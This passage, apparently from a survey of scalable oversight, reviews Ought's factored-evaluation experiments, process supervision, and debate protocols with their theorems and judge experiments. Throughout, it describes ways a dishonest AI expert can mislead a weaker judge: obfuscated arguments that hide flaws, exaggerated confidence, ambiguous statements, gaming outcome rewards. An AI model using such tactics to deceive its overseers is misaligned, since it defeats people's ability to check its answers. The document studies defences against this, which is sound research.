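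The experiments used five mathematical puzzles. One is to find where an item ends up after the same shuffle of 64 items is repeated, say, 32 times. H asks X where the item is after 16 shuffles, then where an item in that position ends up after 16 more. A complete tree for this question would end in 32 lookups, but H needs only two answers from X. On all five puzzles, X learned almost as quickly as a model trained on correct answers. X needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers. However, X needed about twice as much computation per question. Accuracy fell slightly with each level of difficulty, because a harder question depends on several easier answers all being right.

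Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments are no evidence that people can split real questions, because H was a short program. Their case for real questions rests on examples such as comparing two designs for a city's public transport. Waiting to see which design works better takes about ten years. In the meantime, H can ask about usefulness, cost and risks, and split the question of cost into finding comparable projects and working out how this one differs. The split can be inefficient, since X has something to learn from as long as H and several copies of X do even 10% better than one copy. X may also learn a shortcut that treats the question as a whole, since it doesn't have to work the way H does.

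Ought describes factored evaluation as amplification with reinforcement learning. The model X proposes answers, and the human H uses X's answers to subquestions to decide which proposal is better. H then rewards that proposal instead of writing an answer for X to copy.

### Rewarding steps instead of results

Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) places these methods within a broader contrast between supervising outcomes and supervising process. Outcome supervision rewards whatever produced a good final result, while process supervision rewards a step for being sensible at that point. Someone wondering whether iron supplements would help them might look for studies, discard those that are poorly designed or cover people very different from them, and summarize the rest. A supervisor can judge each of these steps without waiting to see how the supplements affect the person's health. The system therefore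 has no outcome measure to game, and the method still works when outcomes come too late to use.

Ought considers the fundamental problem to be breaking a long task into short steps that are meaningful on their own, and factored evaluation is one attempt to solve it. But a developer can nearly always improve a score by adjusting all the steps together, and the steps may then lose their meaning. For example, a component for finding studies could learn to find those that lead to popular summaries. Ought notes that structured systems for vision and language lost out to systems trained as a whole, and that nobody knew how to make structured systems competitive again. Factored evaluation also still depends partly on outcomes, because each expert is rewarded for winning one judge's verdict, and an expert who can mislead that judge gains by doing so.

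OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reported much more reliable results from a reward model trained on individual steps of mathematical solutions, but OpenAI did not know whether this would hold outside mathematics. Three years later, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the evidence for such reward models still comes mainly from mathematics and programming, because open-ended work often lacks labels showing whether a step is right. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* notes that the approach is also called MONA, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval".

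### The reading experiment of 2019

Ought tested factored evaluation with questions about short texts. A typical question was what a reviewer on the music site Pitchfork thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, so they never saw the whole review. Two experts who could read all of it each gave an answer. One answered honestly, and the other tried to trick the judge into accepting a plausible wrong answer. The judge could trust only the quotes, because neither expert was able to lie about a quote or its place in the text.

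The judge could ask up to six questions before deciding. Each question started the same game again with a different judge and two new answers, until a judge chose without asking anything further. If every judge used all six questions, the three levels below the top would contain 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 subquestions. People asked fewer in practice, but in what Ought called an extreme example, 22 participants spent more than two months completing 195 assignments on 42 subquestions without reaching a verdict on the original question. Ought then had the two experts agree to follow just one branch, an idea that debate takes further.

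Ought had expected good strategies to emerge as people tried to win. Many of the strategies worked only under the game's particular rules or for music reviews. Others were more general, such as having the experts split their answers into separate claims with evidence for each, or asking them how the judge should decide and then following that procedure. None seemed sufficient on its own. Even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or a passage, which could let the malicious expert win. Ought reported no success rate and wrote that it had not yet shown that the method works reliably, even for reading comprehension.

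### Claims about film reviews

In its next experiment, described in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought replaced the open-ended game with arguments that had a fixed structure. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then backed the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotes. A different expert added quotes meant to undermine each step. Judges saw one step at a time, without the review or the rest of the argument, and estimated how likely that step's claim was to be true given the evidence.

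Each argument came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotes for and against it. Depth 2 added subclaims between the claim and the quotes, for an average of 4.2 steps. The analysis covers 2,722 judgements of 49 such claim trees, 24 with a true claim and 25 with a false one. At least four people judged each step. Ought took a chosen percentile of their estimates and counted the step as valid if that value was above a chosen threshold. It accepted the claim only if every step was valid.

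Ought considered accepting a false claim worse than rejecting a true one. So for each depth, it looked for the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall (the share of true claims accepted) while keeping precision (the share of accepted claims that were true) above 80%.

| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
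| 1 | 9 | 2 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

At depth 0, the judges had no evidence and were guessing. Their median estimate was 50% for true and false claims alike, and when they had to choose, they judged 20 of 51 claims correctly. Arguments and quotes clearly helped them, but it is less clear that subclaims did. Depth 2 did better than depth 1 by only one true claim and one false one, and some judges at depth 2 had more text to read. (Ought's counts add up to 51 trees each for depths 0 and 1, and 49 for depth 2.) Ought said that its results don't show whether depths 1 and 2 differ.

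The precision of 0.91 comes from just 11 accepted claims. Even if Ought had fixed the settings in advance, 10 out of 11 would be compatible with a true precision anywhere from about 59% to nearly 100%. But Ought chose the settings after seeing the data, and the results depend heavily on them. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, precision at depth 2 was 0.60 and accuracy was 0.59. With the median and a threshold of 75%, accuracy was 0.55, compared with 0.51 for rejecting every claim (25 of the 49 trees). Ought's staff had also written the claims and arguments, with instructions to pick claims that suited depth 2.

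### Evidence that nobody could quote

Judges disagreed widely about the same step and tended to believe what they read, giving most false claims an average above 50%. Ought examined nine false claims that had passed and found that in eight of them, the judges had failed to notice that part of the claim had no support. In one case, the expert claimed that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world even though China had banned the film. The subclaims established that the reviewer emphasized the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading, but the reviewer was excited about its artistic view of history. The opposing expert could only add quotes from the review, so they could not point out that evidence was missing.

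A quote can also mislead when the evidence needed to correct it is scattered through the rest of the text. A claim that a film was about high-school activists rested on quotes that called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, but details that showed this, such as one of them having graduated from college, were hard to fit into a 200-character rebuttal. Ought suggested letting the opposing expert make claims as well as quote, which would help with both failures, but had not tried it.

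Although splitting had shortened the texts, eight of the nine trees also contained steps that were still complex, in which judges had to weigh fine points of wording or decide how evidence and rebuttal fitted together. Among twelve true claims that failed, six relied on indirect evidence that was hard to fit into a small tree, and the experts' mistakes in building the trees contributed to eight of the failures.

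Evans (2020) announced these results on an online forum in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. In the only comment, Wei Dai later asked whether this was Ought's last update on the experiments, since the results were not very conclusive and he could find no sign of the planned follow-ups.

### How errors compound across steps

Under Ought's rule, an argument passes only if every step passes. If each sound step has a 90% chance of passing, a true claim with five sound steps has a 59% chance (0.9⁵). Ought's recall of 0.42 over 4.2 steps is about what we would expect if each sound step had an 81% chance of passing.

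Suppose a false claim has exactly one flawed step, a judge accepts that step 30% of the time, and true and false claims are equally common. The table compares a one-step argument with several ways of judging five steps.

| Argument | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| Five steps, equally hard to judge | 59% | 20% | 75% |
| Five steps, majority of three judges on each | 87% | 19% | 82% |
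| Five easier steps (98% of sound and 10% of flawed steps pass) | 90% | 9% | 91% |

Splitting a claim into more steps helps only if the individual steps become easier to judge. Otherwise, adding four sound steps loses a third of the true claims without improving precision, because judges mistakenly reject some of those steps, and this affects true and false claims equally. Letting a claim pass with one rejected step doesn't solve the problem, because the rejected step is often the flawed one. Under that rule, 92% of true five-step claims would pass, but so would 74% of the false ones.

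Majority voting recovers most of the lost claims if judges make independent mistakes. It doesn't help when a step misleads nearly everyone, as with the missing evidence about the banned film, and a malicious expert would look for steps like that.

### What may not survive splitting

Some meanings belong to a text as a whole. In one review from Ought's experiment, a paragraph described how the heroine endures one small cruelty after another until she snaps. The paragraph as a whole was favourable to the film, but no single sentence conveyed much about the film's quality. Ought expected larger trees to allow for such nuances. Amplification could also help, because in the puzzle experiments X could read everything while H saw only small parts. A model trained this way may pick up the overall effect of a text. But training still rewards or corrects the model according to what H can put together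 from the parts, so if H misses the effect, the model will learn to miss it too.

Splitting a question can still leave a hard judgement to make. Ought's tree for the LASIK question includes the subquestion of what decision to make given all the comparisons, which is about as hard as the original question. That may be acceptable for a patient, because the answer depends largely on how much they mind halos or glasses, which they know better than anyone. In an AI risk assessment, someone has to decide how far a set of test results applies to real use and whether the results share an assumption, and the asker has no special authority on either. These questions could be split further, or experts could propose how to split them, but a judge would then have to recognise a good proposal. If nobody can judge or split a question, the argument that experts do best by being honest fails for every question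 above it in the tree.

The size of the trees is partly a matter of cost. Models are much cheaper than 22 people working for two months, and a trained X can replace whole branches. But a large tree can also spread mistakes, even when everyone means well, because many people decide which subanswers to pass upwards, and they are more likely to repeat an alarming or persuasive mistake than a dull one. Factored evaluation gives some protection by rewarding a competing expert for a better answer at every level, but only where the judge at that level can recognise that the answer is better.

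### Language models in place of participants

Ought first used a model to split questions in 2019. The model was GPT-2, and the system correctly answered about 30% of a standard set of multi-part questions. The closest recent equivalent to Ought's experiments is automated fact-checking, where a model splits a text into claims and the same model or another one checks each claim against evidence.

Models now split plain factual text well. *VetScore* (2026) checks long answers to veterinary questions by splitting them up. A manual review found splitting problems in 11 of 120 passages (9%), mostly minor, such as a slight change in meaning or a pronoun that no longer referred to anything. Correcting these problems changed the scores by an average of only 0.006 across all 120 passages.

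It is less clear that splitting improves verdicts. *Reasoning-CV* (2025) points out that a bad split can produce a wrong verdict even if the checker judges every piece perfectly. For instance, someone might claim that a clinic's complication rate fell because it bought a new laser. If a model splits this into the falling rate and the purchase, both pieces may be true, but nobody checks whether the purchase caused the fall. According to *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025), earlier studies had found no consistent improvement from splitting across texts of different lengths and checkers of different strength. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) proposes that such results conflict because splitting helps only when there is evidence matching each piece and the verdicts on the pieces are reliable, and can otherwise do harm. The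 problem with the banned film resembles a failure of the first condition. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports a similar error in models, which sometimes failed to split a claim with several parts and then accepted it on evidence for only some of them.

Other work adopts Ought's practice of hiding the rest of the problem. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), a model splits a question into subquestions that a stranger could answer, and a fresh copy of the model answers each one without seeing the original question. In one example, the question is which of two coworkers, a woman and a man, is the stronger engineer. The subquestion describes them only by what each did at work, so their sex cannot influence the answer. Isolation can remove irrelevant context as well as context that matters. However, *Decomposed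 Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) concludes that splitting a question doesn't supply facts the model lacks, though it does help the model say "I don't know".

*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) makes splitting part of training. One model splits a task, solves the pieces and evaluates the solutions. When one copy of the model assigns a piece to another, it writes a short rubric before the work starts, so that it cannot later adjust the criteria to fit the result. The paper also notes that in simpler schemes, the reward for solving subtasks does not measure whether they were the right subtasks to create. A judge of the LASIK question has the same problem if every subanswer is correct but nobody asked about driving at night.

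Bowkis and colleagues suggest splitting as one way to supervise fuzzy research tasks, but consider it unclear whether any existing splitting proposal works for such tasks. Results from fact-checking cannot settle this, because the claims being checked usually have evidence that someone can look up, and there is rarely an expert who gains from a wrong verdict and chooses which claims to make with that in mind.

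## Debate between two experts: rules and guarantees

Ought eventually had the experts in its reading experiment follow a single branch of the tree of subquestions. Debate makes this shortcut a rule. Two experts argue for opposing verdicts, each looks for the weakest point in the other's case, and the judge only has to settle the point where the argument ends.

### The rules of the game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the game as a way to train AI systems:

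1. Two experts, Alice and Bob, see the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which of them said the most useful true thing.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses, so each expert tries only to win.

In training, a model can argue against a copy of itself, much as AlphaZero learned Go by playing itself. The verdict is the reward. As in RLHF, a second model can learn to predict the verdicts. After training, the asker can read the answer without running the debate.

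In the paper's example, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali because it is warmer. Alice replies that the asker's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge might feel sure of Bali at first, then of Alaska after hearing about the passport, then of Bali again after hearing about the express service. The debate should therefore continue until one expert has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bob has already shown that Alaska was not the best answer.

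The judge also needs some evidence that neither expert can fake, such as the verified quotes in Ought's experiments. For example, two experts cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin.

### Why one line of argument can be enough

If every statement has ten plausible replies, a debate of six statements is one of a million possible debates. The right answer may depend on all of them, but the judge can decide after reading only one because the experts choose which one it is. If Alice's answer is right, she has a good reply to every objection, including Bob's best. If it is wrong, at least one objection has no good reply, and Bob wins by finding it. The judge can therefore infer from the best objection how the others would have turned out. Irving and colleagues compare this to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The amateur cannot evaluate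 the moves, but can count the score at the end and conclude that the winner is probably the better player.

All of this requires Bob to find the objection that works. Irving and colleagues base their argument on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question.

In a debate about counting primes, Bob can expose a false answer from Alice if he is capable enough. Suppose Alice says there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. The judge cannot count them. Alice has to say how many lie in each half of the range, where the true numbers are 41,538 and 36,960. Her two figures must add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, Alice splits that half again, and after 20 halvings a single number is left. The judge only has to check that Alice's figures add up at each step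 and test whether the last number is prime.

Irving and colleagues generalise this with a theorem about PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes counting problems like this one and perfect play in Go with a limited number of moves. A judge working alone can settle only questions that are quick to answer, but one who sees an expert's solution can also settle questions in NP, where solutions are quick to verify. Each further exchange between two experts may extend this range, and the judge can settle every question in PSPACE if the number of exchanges can grow with the size of the question.

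The theorem assumes that both experts have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge makes no mistakes. In the prime example, Bob has to know the true count in every range Alice mentions. Irving and colleagues call such results "analogies only" and don't expect real models to solve every problem in PSPACE. The analogy is a reason to hope that a weak judge need not limit what an expert can learn, but it isn't evidence about people judging arguments on whether to have LASIK.

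### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano (2020) describe testing debate with human experts and judges, partly on physics problems. Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, most of which led to new rules. Some made an ambiguous statement and later chose whichever meaning suited them. To prevent this, Barnes and Christiano added cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater who doesn't know how the debate continued. Other debaters gained by exaggerating their confidence. If the honest probability of a claim is 98% and a debater says 99.99%, a judge who rewards whoever came closer to the outcome will prefer the exaggeration 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore rewarded debaters using a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters the highest expected reward for reporting their true beliefs.

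They found no remedy for obfuscated arguments. These are false arguments with a few flawed steps among many sound ones, built so that neither expert knows which steps are flawed. Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it has prime factors, but nobody is known to have found them. A dishonest expert who wants to deny that any exist picks a number X and argues as follows:

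1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. It has no prime factor above X.
3. So it has no prime factors.

The honest expert knows that one of the first two claims is false, but can't reliably say which without factoring the number. If the dishonest expert keeps splitting the ranges, almost none of the ranges the judge looks at will contain a factor.

The honest expert can give a better argument, based on a proof that the quick test works. But the dishonest expert can answer that this proof also contains an error somewhere. The judge then has two long arguments, and each expert says the other's must be wrong. Every step of the honest argument would pass inspection, but so would almost every step of the dishonest one, so the judge could rarely tell them apart by checking a few steps.

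Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate, because the honest expert might convince the judge that finding factors is much harder than checking the proof. They were more worried about physics, where they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they had been studying and the two sides' arguments looked alike. Honest arguments were also long, and one had over 20 steps before more than one branch reached a point that a judge could decide. Judges often needed to be at least 99% confident in a step to favour the honest side.

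The difficulty is that expert judgment can rest on experience rather than argument. A surgeon who has seen many similar eyes may have good reason to be 90% sure that a patient will do badly after LASIK, but no argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. If she constructs one, it won't reflect how she reached her view. Her experience may then be little help in finding a flaw in someone else's step-by-step argument. Barnes and Christiano expect the same of trained models, and they think the problem also limits iterated amplification.

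They conclude that a judge can trust an argument if a random search would probably expose a flaw whenever the argument fails. This is true of short arguments and of arguments that fail only if many of their steps are wrong. Later protocols develop these two cases.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) restricts debate to arguments an expert can write out in full. In the simplest version, Alice writes down every step, Bob names one he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can find any wrong step by going through them all. The honest expert needs little more computation than solving the problem would take, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

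Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover steps that people disagree on. Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice leaves out one study and estimates that 75% of people would say it has a clear methodological flaw. If Bob disputes this estimate, a sample of people read the study. Alice wins if the share who say it has such a flaw is close enough to 75%, and otherwise Bob wins.

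This version must also assume a limit, K, on how far small errors can add up. If every estimate is off by at most one percentage point, the probability of the conclusion may change by at most K points. Without such a limit, small errors in 1,000 estimates could lead to a wrong conclusion even if no single one is bad enough to dispute. The number of human judgements grows with the square of K. By the paper's formula, it is about 20 million for a single disputed step even when K is 1, so the theorem describes how the number grows but is not a guide to how many judgements to plan for in practice.

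The experts must also be able to predict accurately what people would say about any step, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit that this may assume too much ability. Someone also has to write out the whole argument, which for a large computer program would mean documenting how and why every part works. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) consider this a significant sacrifice, because the original game let experts go straight to the disputed detail.

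### Betting on where the error is

Prover-estimator debate, the protocol in the 2025 paper, keeps the branching argument but gives Bob a different task. He no longer has to say which step is wrong and instead says how likely each step is to be true:

1. Alice makes a claim, and Bob gives a probability that it is true.
2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for those.
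3. Alice picks one subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They treat that subclaim in the same way, and continue until they reach a claim that the judge can decide.

Alice earns an amount equal to Bob's error if she correctly says whether his probability is too high or too low, and loses the same amount if she doesn't. In the last round, the judge's verdict determines the error. In earlier rounds, Alice can earn money if Bob's probabilities for the subclaims don't fit the probability he gave for the claim above them.

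To see how this deals with obfuscation, suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither expert knows which. Bob gives each a 90% probability of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, she earns 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, which averages to zero. She could do better only if she knew more than Bob about where the flaw is. An honest Alice who knows that all ten are true can earn 0.1 from each by saying "too low".

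Bob could exploit this against an honest Alice by spreading his doubt across many subclaims. If she needs 50 subclaims and all of them must be true, he can give each a 2% chance of being false and still doubt her conclusion completely, by supposing that exactly one is false. Alice can then win only 0.02 on any subclaim. The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments. An argument has stability ρ if its conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. A 2% doubt about each subclaim casts at most 8% doubt on the conclusion if ρ is 4, but can cast 100% doubt on it if ρ is 50.

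Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice wins against any Bob if her argument is stable and she understands it at every level. They also prove that for any dishonest Alice there is a Bob who beats her on average, using an amount of computation related to hers. The second result doesn't require a stable argument, so a fragile argument loses even if its conclusion is true. They accept this because nobody could tell such an argument from a fragile argument for something false.

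Bob's extra computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. The factor is 512 for three subclaims and over a billion for ten. The original proof also wrongly defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Chen, Li and Xun, who joined as authors, found the error and corrected it in 2026 by using each subclaim's own probability instead.

### Checking a random piece of evidence

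Those three researchers and Brown-Cohen then found a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice again splits her claim into subclaims, but she has to say which of them are true. Bob may object that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, and if he is right, Alice loses. If he does not object, he picks one subclaim at random, and the debate continues there.

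Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 published papers on a question support her view, and lists 66 that she says do. A majority is 50, so if her claim is false, at most 49 papers support her view and at least 17 of her 66 entries are false. Even if Bob doesn't know which ones, picking an entry at random gives him at least a 17 in 66 chance of choosing a false one, which is slightly better than one in four.

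Alice then has to defend that entry with further evidence. Suppose she again lists 99 pieces and says that 66 of them support her, and the same happens once more before the judge decides a single point. The chance that Bob reaches a false statement at the third level is at least ¼ × ¼ × ¼, or 1 in 64. One debate would let most lies through, but the experts can repeat it. The chance that Alice gets through n debates without being caught is at most (63/64)ⁿ, which falls below 5% after 191 debates. The judge has then decided 191 points, whereas the full tree has 99³, or 970,299.

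The saving depends on how much support Alice has to spare. The table shows how many debates are needed for a 95% chance of catching her at depth 3. It uses the exact shares, so its figure for 66 papers is slightly below 191.

| Papers that Alice counts in favour | False entries if her claim is false | Chance of picking one | Debates needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 of 99 | at least 50 | 51% | 22 |
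| 66 of 99 | at least 17 | 26% | 174 |
| 55 of 99 | at least 6 | 11% | about 2,300 |
| 50 of 99 | at least 1 | 2% | about 374,000 |

If Alice claims that 50 of 99 papers support her, a single false entry would reverse the majority, and random picks would rarely find it. Bob therefore objects that her argument is too sensitive to errors. The rules set a limit on sensitivity in advance, and Alice loses if her argument exceeds it, even if all 50 papers do support her. Li and colleagues defend this as a natural restriction, because people's judgements are imprecise and an argument that fails if any one of them is wrong deserves suspicion.

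Sensitivity has an exact definition that applies to more than majorities. Bob gives each subclaim a weight so that any set of errors that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, while keeping the sum of all the weights as small as possible. That sum is the argument's fractional block sensitivity, which equals the ρ in the stability condition. Bob then picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, so if the errors reverse the conclusion, he picks one of them with a probability of at least 1/ρ. In the example, each of the 66 papers has a weight of 1/17, and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9.

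An argument that depends on a single fact has a ρ of 1, because Bob knows exactly where to look. Long chains can have a much higher ρ. If an argument has 50 steps and all of them have to be right, each step has a weight of 1 and ρ is 50. Ought's rule has this form, since a claim passes only if all its steps pass.

Suppose the conclusion of an AI risk assessment requires one shared assumption to be true and at least six of ten tests to be sound. The assumption alone can reverse the conclusion, so its weight is 1. It takes five unsound tests to do the same, so each test has a weight of 1/5. So ρ is 3, and Bob examines the assumption a third of the time. But if the assumption is that the system cannot tell a test from real use, the debate has to continue down to points that a person can decide correctly, and such points may not exist.

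Alice must also be able to answer every question in her own tree, so the surgeon who relies on experience is still at a disadvantage if she has to defend her view in Alice's role. Bob's task is easier than in the original game, because he only needs to understand how the subclaims support the conclusion.

### What honesty earns under each protocol

In the 2026 protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy, the best choice for each expert whatever the other does. Bob bases his probabilities on the structure of Alice's argument, so he doesn't have to guess how she lies. He finds a false entry at the guaranteed rate wherever she puts them.

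Prover-estimator debate has only a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then chooses the best response. For every way Alice might lie, Bob has a strategy that beats her, but different lies may require different strategies. Suppose Alice always hides errors in her statistics and Bob learns to doubt statistics. If she then starts to misquote her sources, he has to learn again, and she benefits in the meantime. Both experts change constantly during training, so Li and colleagues expect a dominant strategy to be much easier to train towards.

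The 2025 guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. This may be enough for a training signal, but an expert who is right on nearly all of them could still be wrong about whether one particular AI system is safe. The 2026 guarantee applies to each question separately.

The incentive to be honest is weak in a single debate, however. With +1 for winning and −1 for losing, Alice scores 1 in the example if she is honest and can average 0.97 if she lies. The difference becomes large only if she must win a series of debates to get the reward. Even an expert who debates honestly and wins may have other aims. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that several true arguments may win, so the expert can choose among them with those aims in mind.

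### A limit on what checking can achieve

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better under the same assumptions. If each step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the tree is d levels deep, being right with probability 1 − ε requires at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ judgements. For a ρ of 4, a depth of 3 and an error rate of 5%, that is 58 judgements, about a third of the 191 in the example. The count includes Bob's own predictions of what a person would say, so it wouldn't fall if he made them privately and left the judge a single point to decide.

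The reason is that a checker who examines only a few of the final points will rarely look at some set of points that would reverse the conclusion if their answers were different. The checker can't tell the real world from one where those answers are different unless they happen to examine one of those points. The proof holds even when the checker can see the whole tree and has an honest Bob's help. It assumes that the final questions are all different, since otherwise one answer could settle many of them.

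The proof also treats human judgement as a black box that returns a verdict on any question but doesn't show how it was reached. All earlier theoretical work on debate made the same assumption. Verdicts on some points then imply nothing about verdicts on others, so the checker has to look at each one. Some of the most powerful results on checking computations avoid this by using the program's code, but human judgement has no code that anyone can read. Li and colleagues think a milder assumption might still help. Real judgements have some structure, since a person who finds one study's sample too small will probably object to a similar study for the same reason. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, use assumptions about structure to do without the second expert.

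A real judge also makes mistakes, which the guarantee for the 2026 protocol doesn't allow for. If the judge is wrong on 1% of points at random, an honest Alice wins all 191 debates only about 15% of the time. The asker could instead count Alice's losses rather than requiring her to win every debate. Alice would then lose about 1% of debates if honest and 2.5% or more if lying, and it would take roughly 800 debates to tell an honest Alice from a lying one with 95% reliability. If the judge's mistakes follow a pattern that Alice can exploit, running more debates won't help.

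### Learning the truth from verdicts

These guarantees show that honest strategies win, but not that training will find them. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies training directly. In its model, one expert, Alice, proposes an answer to each question, and the other, Bob, replies to her arguments. At first neither knows how the judge decides, and they learn only from the verdicts. A wrong answer from Alice counts as a mistake, but nobody tells the experts which answers were wrong.

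In one of their examples, Alice repeatedly faces the same yes-or-no question and chooses an answer and one of two arguments. The decisive argument always leads the judge to the truth, while the weak one leads the judge to accept whatever Bob says. Alice doesn't know which argument is which, so she keeps any combination that wins and replaces any that loses. If Bob always contradicts her, only the right answer with the decisive argument wins, and she finds it after 1.5 losses on average. If Bob always agrees with her, a wrong answer with the weak argument also wins, so she never has a reason to change it if she starts there, which happens a quarter of the time.

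Bob might agree with Alice if his training minimises his worst-case losses. In the worst case, Alice always has the right answer and the decisive argument, so Bob loses every debate whatever he does, and all his strategies are equally good by that standard. Lechner and colleagues therefore propose counting only the losses Bob could have avoided, known as regret. In this example, minimising regret is enough to make him contradict her.

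In one example, the right answer to most questions is "no", but Alice, one of the two experts, can be sure of winning with that answer only if she picks the right one of two arguments, and the right one varies unpredictably from question to question. She may therefore lose many debates in which her answer is true. Lechner and colleagues prove that opposed experts who minimise their worst-case regret can still be wrong in half of all rounds, while experts who cooperate make at most one mistake. Their proof uses a constructed worst case, so it doesn't show that opposed experts usually fail to learn.

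Wrong verdicts are a problem even for experts who cooperate. Suppose the experts would make at most d mistakes with a perfect judge. Lechner and colleagues construct cases in which k wrong verdicts lead to a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. In ordinary learning, the learner is shown the answer after each attempt, and if k of those answers are wrong, they add little more than k mistakes in the long run. If a judge errs in 100 of 10,000 debates and d is 10, the experts could make on the order of 1,000 mistakes, an error rate of around 10% compared with the judge's 1%. Their error rate might never fall to the judge's.

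Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers explore training with cooperating experts. In their model, these experts share the goal of making as few mistakes as possible, but an asker cannot assume that experts who care only about their score have this goal. Nor can the asker reward them directly for avoiding mistakes, since that would require knowing which answers were mistakes. If the score depended only on the judge's verdict, two cooperating experts would do best by agreeing on whatever the judge finds convincing.

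## Experiments with judges who know less than the experts

The guarantees for debate assume that both experts play well and that the judge settles the last point correctly. Only experiments can show how real people and models behave in these roles. Debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody can check, but researchers need to know the right answers to count a judge's mistakes. They therefore use questions with known answers and weaken the judge by withholding both the answers and something the judge would need to find them. If the judge still gets the answers right with the experts' help, the protocol has made up for what was missing.

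Judges can have less information, skill or reasoning ability than the experts. A judge lacks information when the expert has read a story or trial report that the judge cannot see. A layperson looking at the same eye scan as a surgeon lacks skill. A small model checking a large model's program may have all the facts and the relevant training but still reason less well about the problem. An accurate quotation can supply missing information at once, but it does little for a judge who cannot follow the reasoning. LASIK patients mainly lack information and skill. People assessing an AI system more capable than themselves would also reason less well than it does.

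### An assistant that is often wrong

Cotra (2021) proposed a version of this design called sandwiching. The name refers to the model's ability, which lies between that of laypeople and experts. The laypeople try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts only grade the result at the end. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified form in which an answer key replaced the experts and participants could only chat with the model.

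One task used multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, which covers many specialised subjects, so the participants lacked skill. The other, QuALITY, asks about stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for a story that normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, so they lacked information. Each task had five participants, who answered 100 questions with the assistant and then another 100 without it.

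| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Participants with the assistant, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the assistant did about ten points better than the assistant alone. Participants learned to trust its facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. With the stories, one reliable method was to ask the assistant for a quotation and then look it up.

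Their confidence rose as well, from 54% to 80% on the exam questions. When the group's vote was as confident as the scale allowed, only 81% of its answers were right. Unlike real overseers, the participants saw the right answer after every question, so they could learn which methods worked. Bowman and colleagues left out one participant per task who had done better alone than the best model. The assistant made mistakes, but unlike an expert who cares only about the score, it had no reward for getting a wrong answer accepted.

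### Arguments about short stories

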